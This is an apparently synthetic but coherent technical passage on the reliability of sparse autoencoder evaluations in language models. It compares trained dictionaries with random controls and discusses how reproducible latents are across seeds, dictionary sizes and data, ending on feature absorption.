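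Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. The noise control favours the first. If a transformer's layers could produce sparse structure from any input, they should have produced it from noise, but explained variance was often far lower and reconstruction error tended to grow from layer to layer. This is only weak evidence, because the noise control uses trained layers, and random layers might behave differently.

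A dictionary can achieve good compression even if the model has learned nothing. The risk that it describes the text rather than the model is therefore a practical concern, at least for latents that follow single words.

### What the average score hides

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of trained and random transformers differ in kind even where their scores agree. To measure this, they took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token type $t$. The entropy of those shares is

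$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across tokens is 0 if the latent fires only on "Fest" and about 2.3 if it divides its activation equally among ten different tokens.

The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained transformers but stayed low throughout in the random ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result for shuffled weights.

Latents suggest learning when they combine high entropy with a high interpretability score, meaning that they fire on many different tokens that a single description covers. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the latents of the noise control have it too. In Pythia-6.9B, some of the trained model's latents had both high entropy and high scores. For the random versions, the score tended to fall as entropy rose. Heap and colleagues conclude that "only Transformers trained on natural language produce more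 complex semantic features".

One latent from layer 8 of the trained model illustrates the difference from the random controls. Its strongest activations are all on the word "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority", so it may depend on the previous word as well as the current one. A few examples aren't enough to establish this, but the single-token latents can all be explained without the previous word.

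The average score does not reflect how abstract the latents are, because a latent for "Fest" counts as much as a latent for an abstract idea. Abstract latents may even score lower, because they are harder to describe. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, where latents should be most abstract, the trained model's scores fell.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that a trained model's dictionary contains meaningful learned features. They say their results don't imply that such dictionaries lack these features. Tests that require something a random model can't have are more informative. In the chess and Othello tests, for instance, trained models did clearly better than random ones.

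### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues used the second kind of control. They kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value can't fall below 0.8. The encoder again trains normally.
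- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.

The random controls were compared with fully trained autoencoders on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. All had an expansion factor of 32, giving 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

On layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 0.85 of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 0.79, the frozen-decoder version 0.58 and the frozen-encoder version 0.60. The soft-frozen version left about 40% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the frozen-decoder version left nearly three times as much.

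The scores for the BatchTopK autoencoders at the same L0 were:

| Layer | Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 | Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| | Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| | Editing (RAVEL) | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
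| Gemma, 19 | Explained variance | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
| | Probing, five latents | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| | Editing (RAVEL) | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama, 16 | Explained variance | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| | Probing, one latent | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| | Probing, five latents | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
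| | Editing (RAVEL) | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents per dictionary and judged 100 passages for each latent, half of which activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The trained BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The frozen decoder in the table is only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point along the directions in which activations vary most. When the directions are spread evenly over the space instead, the decoder's explained variance on layer 12 falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

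Evenly spread directions can explain a lot of variance, as the earlier estimate for planted features showed. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 to a given target, so each step of the same search removes about 0.8% of the squared length. After 160 steps, $0.992^{160} \approx 28\%$ is left, so random directions could explain roughly 70% of the variance of activations with no structure. An explained variance of 0.57 from a frozen decoder is therefore not very surprising, and the 0.85 of a trained dictionary is less far above the random baseline than it looks.

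### Do the controls match trained autoencoders?

The paper's first abstract reported that the controls "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72), and editing (0.73 against 0.72).

These headline figures combine the best results of different controls. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing, and the interpretability figure is also close to the soft-frozen result. Two of the three matches therefore depend on the soft-frozen decoder, the control that restricts learning least.

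A limit of 0.8 sounds strict, but it leaves room for a lot of learning. Take a latent whose decoder direction starts at $w_0$, and a feature direction $f$ perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1, because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Its similarity to $w_0$ is 0.8, so the control allows it. Its similarity to $f$ is 0.6, compared with about 0.09 for the best of 73,728 random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction's similarity to a target has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$, so 0.6 is nearly 29 standard deviations from zero.

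If the latent starts out with a similarity of $s$ to the feature, it can reach

$$0.8\,s + 0.6\sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

For the luckiest latent, with $s = 0.09$, this is 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This is correct, and it means a soft-frozen latent can practically never point straight at a feature. But it doesn't follow that the control must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments", as they infer. A similarity of 0.8 lets a latent turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which is a large adjustment in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

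The limit was meant to reflect how ordinary training works. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, against a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions had hardly moved. After 10%, it was 0.82, and the directions' similarities to their starting positions were concentrated near 0.8. On those figures, the soft-frozen dictionary is much more like an ordinary dictionary early in training than a random one. Most of the improvement in reconstruction comes this early, so a partly trained dictionary is a poor substitute for one that has learned nothing.

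Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls still train the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the better control for these two scores. It scores clearly worse than the trained dictionary, especially on interpretability.

For almost every feature, the soft-frozen dictionary's latents can't exceed a similarity of about 0.67, so at the usual threshold of 0.8 it would have recovered practically nothing. Yet it scores about as well as the trained dictionary on interpretability and editing. These scores therefore can't show that decoder directions are accurate, even if they do show that the autoencoder has learned something.

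### The floor of the editing score

On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, trained dictionaries score 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL's editing test, and every control scores at least 0.49. These close scores are weak evidence that the controls edit as well as the trained dictionaries, because an edit can score about 0.5 without isolating the intended attribute. RAVEL averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Replacing everything about Paris with Tokyo scores roughly 1 and 0, which also averages about 0.5.

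On those layers, the random controls match the trained dictionaries because even the trained dictionaries do barely better than an edit that does nothing. These layers may be too late for the test, if the model has already copied the necessary information from the city's name to later positions.

Layer 12 of Gemma is the only one of the three layers where trained dictionaries edit well, and the controls' scores differ there. The frozen decoder's score above the floor of 0.5 is a quarter of the trained dictionary's, and the frozen encoder's is nearly two thirds. The soft-frozen decoder scores slightly higher than the trained dictionary. The frozen encoder does surprisingly well for latents with random firing patterns, perhaps partly because some of the score reflects the optimiser's search for latents to swap.

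### Which gaps are larger than the noise

The frozen decoder comes closest to matching the trained dictionary on single-latent probing. On layer 12 of Gemma, it scores 0.03 lower than the trained BatchTopK dictionary, and at an L0 of 225 the two score the same. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and probing selects the one that predicts the concept best.

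But the comparison is also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* puts the smallest reliable difference at 0.035 for the original five datasets. The gap here is only 0.03, and differences between training runs would add to the noise. The gap is therefore compatible with both no difference and a moderate one. The larger set of 113 datasets would have been much better for this comparison.

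The same problem affects interpretability. The audit's noise estimate of 0.016 is for an average over 1,000 latents. If the noise comes mostly from which latents the test samples, it grows to about $0.016 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.036$ with 200 latents, which is larger than the 0.02 gap between the trained and soft-frozen dictionaries.

Other gaps are much too large to dismiss. With five latents per probe, the trained dictionary on layer 12 beats the controls by 0.05 to 0.13. In the audit, the combined editing score was reliable to 0.004, so the frozen decoder's gap of 0.17 is about 40 times the scoring noise.

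The revised paper reports significance tests for 30 comparisons, covering five versions of the controls, two types of autoencoder and three layers. The fully trained dictionary is significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on editing. On Llama, it does not differ significantly from the soft-frozen decoder on probing or editing. It is therefore fair to say that the soft-frozen decoder "matches" the trained dictionary on some scores, but the word describes the controls as a group poorly.

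### Replies and the researchers' own reading

Much of the response to Heap and colleagues concerned how they scored the latents. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but thought the automated interpretability pipeline partly explained them. This is a second-hand summary of posts on Twitter, so it's weak evidence of what the researchers think. The commenter also found it unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

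The objection is still plausible for other reasons. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that such scores depend on both the quality of the explanations and the interpretability of the latents. Some descriptions in Heap and colleagues' paper are poor. For example, one latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

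Heap and colleagues also trained much smaller autoencoders on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These explained clearly less variance but had similar interpretability scores. If the score hardly changes when the dictionary changes this much, its failure to separate trained from random transformers is less surprising. This explains the result but doesn't justify relying on the score, and researchers use the same pipeline to argue that their latents are meaningful.

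Korznikov and colleagues have described their results in stronger and weaker terms. In a summary posted with the paper, they wrote that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are "barely better than random baselines", and in the abstract of the first version they concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They ended that same version by calling the work "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm", and in the revised version they called it a "critique of current evaluation methodology".

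The weaker reading, that the scores are no evidence that a trained dictionary is good, fits the evidence better. If the scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, a trained dictionary could tie with a random control and still be good. The experiments on planted features do show dictionaries failing, but they used artificial activations.

### A protocol for running the controls

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen controls alongside any new type of autoencoder, with the same data and settings, and judging them by the same scores. They advise using several random seeds where possible and considering each score separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Adding random transformers and a few checks on the scores gives a fuller procedure:

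1. Decide which claim the score is supposed to support, and choose the control to fit. A claim about what the model learned needs a random model. A claim about when latents fire needs a frozen encoder, and a claim about decoder directions needs a frozen decoder.
2. Make two random copies of the model with the same mean and variance for each weight matrix, one with random embeddings and one with the trained embeddings. Train the same autoencoder on each, at the same L0 and on the same text.
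3. Train the frozen controls on the real model. Treat the soft-frozen decoder as a test of how accurate the directions need to be, since it is too permissive to represent no learning.
4. Work out the floor of each score, such as 0.5 for an edit that does nothing. If the trained dictionary is close to the floor, drop the score for that layer.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds for both the dictionary and the controls, and check that the gap exceeds the noise.

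If the dictionary and the random control each have five runs, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.63\sigma$. To be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test, the gap must be at least 2.3 standard errors, or about $1.5\sigma$.

A gap can be reliable and still be small. To judge its size, let $S$ be the trained dictionary's score, $C$ the control's score and $F$ the floor. The share of the score that depends on the learning removed by the control is

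$$G = \frac{S - C}{S - F}$$

$G$ has no standard threshold, but one half is a natural minimum for saying that a score mainly reflects learning. When $G$ is lower, the control's score is more than halfway from the floor to the trained score.

On layer 12 of Gemma, the BatchTopK dictionary passes this test for editing against the frozen decoder ($G = 0.75$) but fails against the frozen encoder ($G = 0.36$). For single-latent probing, $G$ is 0.13 against the frozen decoder and 0.38 against the frozen encoder. The controls therefore reproduce most, but not all, of the trained dictionary's probing score, so that score alone is little evidence that the autoencoder learned anything.

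Averages matter less when the claim is about one latent. A fair test compares that latent with the best latent for the same concept in each control's dictionary, chosen from the same number of candidates and tested on new text. Without the same selection, the trained dictionary has an unfair advantage, because the best of 73,728 latents will look good on the text used to select it.

The two random copies of the model would be particularly useful for interpreting a latent that fires on Arabic script. In the copy with random embeddings, the tokens of Arabic text have unrelated vectors, so a single latent that covers most of them would be hard to find. In the copy with trained embeddings, those vectors may already share a direction. If a similar latent appears in the second copy but not the first, the model has learned to represent Arabic script in its embeddings, and the latent is not evidence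 that the later layers learned anything about it.

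## Repeating the training with other seeds, sizes and data

Even if a dictionary beats every random control, many other dictionaries might do so too. A direct check is to train the autoencoder again and see whether the same latents reappear. Most researchers change only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Changing the size of the dictionary is a harder test. If the model has a definite set of features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents found by the smaller one and add new ones.

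### Matching the latents of two runs

The order of latents is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair up those of the two runs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, apply it separately to the encoder rows and the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared if both pairings match it with the same latent and both similarities are at least 0.7.

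Suppose two runs, A and B, have four latents each, with these similarities between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2. Pairing A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total similarity of 1.10, while pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives 1.60. The algorithm therefore pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3, A3 with B2, and A4 with B4. Suppose the encoder rows give the same pairs, with similarities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.35. Only A1 and A3 pass both thresholds, so the shared fraction is 50%.

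Other common measures give different numbers for the same two runs. Three of the four latents in A (75%) have a decoder direction in B with a similarity of at least 0.7, and the average decoder similarity of the four pairs is 0.74. Published figures are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same measure.

Matches above 0.7 almost never arise by chance if the two runs start from different weights. If they start from the same weights, and a latent keeps a similarity of 0.84 to its starting direction in both, the two versions will have a similarity of about $0.84^2 \approx 0.71$ even if the runs moved it in unrelated directions. This is a risk because decoder directions can stay close to their starting positions for much of training. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries in its original Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, so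 matches between those dictionaries are weaker evidence than matches between dictionaries with different seeds.

### How many latents return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

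The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders, even at similar sparsity.

Latents vary a great deal in how likely they are to return in another run, and many have almost no chance. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If each latent had the same 42% chance of returning in any other run, only about $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have no match. The low overlap could still arise because the model has far more features than the dictionary has latents, and each run finds a different sample of them. Every latent could then be correct, but some features would have to be much more likely to be found than others.

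These unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to describe. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.27, fired on punctuation and short connecting words. A latent can therefore have an obvious meaning without being reproducible, and any single run probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find.

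Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete and universal list of the features that the model uses. The evidence against a complete list is strong, since two dictionaries that share only 30% of their latents can't both be that list. The implications for the model are less clear. Paulo and Belrose attribute the low overlap to the many local optima of the training loss. If they are right, the overlap is evidence that no single trained dictionary is the right one, but a right one might still exist that training fails to reach.

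### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely individual latents are to return when an autoencoder is retrained with a different seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

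Gerasimov and colleagues also deleted random samples of stable and unstable latents, taking four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their weaker activity. Deleting the unstable latents made little difference to the reconstruction's explained variance or the model's predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

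A low shared fraction is therefore poor grounds for rejecting a particular latent. Someone who cares about one latent can check whether it returns by doing five more runs, rather than 96. A latent with a 95% chance of returning in any one run will return in at least four of the five 98% of the time, while one with a 5% chance will almost never do so.

Even an unstable latent can reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane is real, but the choice of directions within it is nearly arbitrary, as in the earlier example of rotated lines.

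Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar happens in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of different runs cover much the same subspace. By their measure of effective dimension, that subspace has roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so this overlap is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. The researchers say they have shown one way instability can arise, but not that it explains every case.

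### Changing the size of the dictionary

A latent that returns with every seed may still not be one of the model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a good reason for this doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. When they compared two ReLU dictionaries of the same size for GPT-2, 94% of latents matched at a similarity above 0.7, but dictionaries of different sizes agreed less well.

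In their first comparison, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the effect on the reconstruction, a technique they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably already represented the same information, which the reconstruction now counts twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they used a similarity threshold of 0.7 to predict whether a latent would lower or raise the error.

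Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. Adding those 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent is active, squared error rises by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and larger dictionaries in the series kept adding latents of this kind.

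The remaining latents could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary, but often not one for one. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as if they were combinations of them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one.

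The training loss favours the nine combinations. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has a value of 1, the L1 penalty with two latents is $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation exactly with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. This advantage is the same for every seed, so all the runs could learn a "blue square" latent as an artefact of the loss, even though the model represents only colour and shape.

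Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents, and the second described each one's direction using about 4 of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

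This is decent evidence that many latents in large dictionaries have parts, but not that the parts are the model's real units. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the remainder may be specific to Einstein. A model could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germans, perhaps because similar words tend to follow all of them. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units either. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

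The loss and the text can't explain all of the stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, even though automated interpretability scores could still be high. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned. It may also depend on the sparsity penalty, and comparing seeds at a single size can't separate the two influences.

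### Changing the amount of training data

A reproducible latent should also reappear when the amount of training data changes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with four types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They trained on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each resulting dictionary with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million.

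The usual scores changed little. On Gemma, BatchTopK autoencoders trained on 5 million activations recovered on average only 0.007 less of the loss than the reference, and there was no reliable difference in single-latent probing. But far fewer latents matched, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent:

| Model | Type | Shared at 5 million | At 25 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
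| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Two dictionaries can score about the same while having almost no latents in common. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a little data is often enough for reconstruction, but that anyone studying individual latents should check whether those latents are reproducible.

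The scores are similar partly because loss recovered is an insensitive measure. On Qwen3-8B, one BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million activations recovered 98.4% of the loss, and its reference recovered 98.9%. The scores differ by only half a percentage point, but the first autoencoder leaves about 45% more of the loss unrecovered.

The low shared fractions are also hard to attribute to the amount of data alone. Two dictionaries trained on the full 500 million from different seeds might share only 30 or 40% of their latents, in which case Gemma's 29% at 50 million would already be close to the maximum. The length of training may also have differed. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once, but these can't both be true if the batch size stayed the same.

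Ghosh and colleagues also report that, for Gemma's BatchTopK autoencoder at 5 million, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although only 2% passed the similarity threshold. They take this to mean that recognisable counterparts appear early and become more similar with more data.

Shared starting weights are at least as good an explanation. In two of the three example pairs for Gemma's ReLU autoencoders, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. In one of these pairs, the similarity is below 0.2. One latent fires on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and the other fires on mathematical formatting and LaTeX code, so the two may have little in common except their starting weights.

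### Making dictionaries more consistent

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat low overlap as a problem to fix rather than a limit of the method. They argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If a latent disappears in the next run, other researchers can't replicate findings about it and have to label the new dictionary from scratch. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration, but they want evidence of stability before anyone relies on a latent for claims about causes or safety.

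Song and colleagues measure consistency as the average similarity of the decoder directions after one-to-one matching, ignoring sign. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents above a strict threshold rather than an average, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries on a different part of the model and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

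Studies disagree about whether TopK or ReLU autoencoders are more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and later Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite. Many of the ReLU latents in Song and colleagues' experiment hardly ever fired and lowered the ReLU average, which may explain some of the difference.

The average also hides how much consistency depends on frequency. In the TopK dictionaries, the most common latents had an average similarity of 0.96 to their partners, and the rarest had 0.51. A high overall average is therefore weak evidence that a latent for something rare is consistent.

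Song and colleagues propose consistency as a substitute for recovery when the true features are unknown. They treat it as a practical lower bound on recovery because, in their artificial data, the two mostly rose and fell together and consistency was usually lower. With 160 latents for 80 features, for instance, recovery was 0.95 but consistency was only 0.77, because different runs filled the spare latents differently. The coloured shapes are a case where this bound can fail. If every run learns the nine combinations, consistency is 1, but each latent has a similarity of only 0.71 to the nearest true feature.

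Freezing every decoder at the same random directions would make all runs perfectly consistent, but the decoders would have learned nothing. A method that improves consistency therefore needs to show some other benefit, and several existing methods do worse in other ways. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK at a similar L0.

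Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that three runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one dictionary. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they didn't train one.

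Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several autoencoders first, and it doesn't remove combinations that every run learns.

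Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder directions can go. They work on vision models, where ordinary TopK dictionaries for DINOv2 had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between seeds. In an archetypal autoencoder, each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$f_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

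Fel and colleagues keep every dictionary direction within the region the data occupy (their convex hull), which makes the dictionaries much more consistent. A relaxed version allows small departures from that region and reconstructs about as well as ordinary autoencoders. A gain in consistency needs additional evidence, such as tests of whether the dictionaries recover the directions a classifier uses and separate artificial mixtures of images. Fel and colleagues ran both tests and report good results for the relaxed version.

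A strict archetypal autoencoder requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of activations, which can exclude true features. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, and exactly two are active at a time, each with value 1. The activations are then $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. No weighted average of them lies along $(1,0,0)$, the direction of the first feature. The closest is the average of the first two, $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with that direction. The autoencoder therefore cannot learn the first feature's exact direction with any seed. The relaxed version can get closer, depending on how far the researcher lets the directions move from these averages.

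## Recognising wrong features in a dictionary that scores well

Every training run can learn the same wrong features if those features give a lower loss. For example, a model might have only two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Each has value 1 whenever it is present. A occurs alone in 8% of activations and together with B in another 2%. B never occurs alone.

Two dictionaries, each with two latents, reconstruct all of these activations exactly:

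| | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ and $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Latents active when A is alone | the first | the first |
| Latents active when A and B are present | both | only the second |
| Average number active | $0.08 + 2 \times 0.02 = 0.12$ | $0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$ |
| Average L1 cost (before multiplying by $\lambda$) | 0.12 | $0.08 + 0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.108$ |

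The merged dictionary is sparser by either measure. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the merged codes without a bias. The first latent's encoder row is $A - B$, which gives 1 when A is alone and 0 when B is also present. The second latent's row is $\sqrt{2}B$, which gives 0 when A is alone and $\sqrt{2}$ when both are present.

The first latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with A, so it counts as perfectly recovered if only directions are checked, even though it doesn't fire on a fifth of A's occurrences. The second latent fires exactly when B is present, so checking only when it fires would miss that its direction has a cosine similarity of just 0.71 with B.

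Training can also move gradually from the true dictionary to the merged one. Suppose the second latent's direction is proportional to $\alpha A + B$. To reconstruct $A + B$, the first latent needs the value $1-\alpha$ and the second needs $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. Their sum falls from 2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$, so every step towards the merger lowers the L1 penalty. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally and also shows that TopK favours the full merger, because merging frees one of the $k$ latents for something else.

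The merger works only because B implies A. If B also occurred alone, the merged dictionary would have to subtract A to reconstruct it, and latents can't be negative. But because B always comes with A, the activations fit equally well with a model that has two mutually exclusive features, "A without B" and "A with B". To call the merged dictionary wrong, a researcher needs evidence from outside the autoencoder that the model represents A as one variable in both cases.

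### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A latent for a general feature stops firing in some cases, and a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction instead. They first produced absorption with four perpendicular artificial features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the merged dictionary for that pair but still recovered the other two.

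"A is for Absorption" tests dictionaries from a language model on a feature that can be verified for any input, the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word and looked for the closest latent in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries. In every dictionary, the latents had a lower F1 score than the probes.

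One latent in layer 3 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as the first latent normally would.

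Chanin and colleagues then ablated the active latents (set them to zero) and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S direction from this latent, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. This outside evidence, which the two-feature example lacks, shows that the model relied on the S direction inside a latent that appears to mean only "short".

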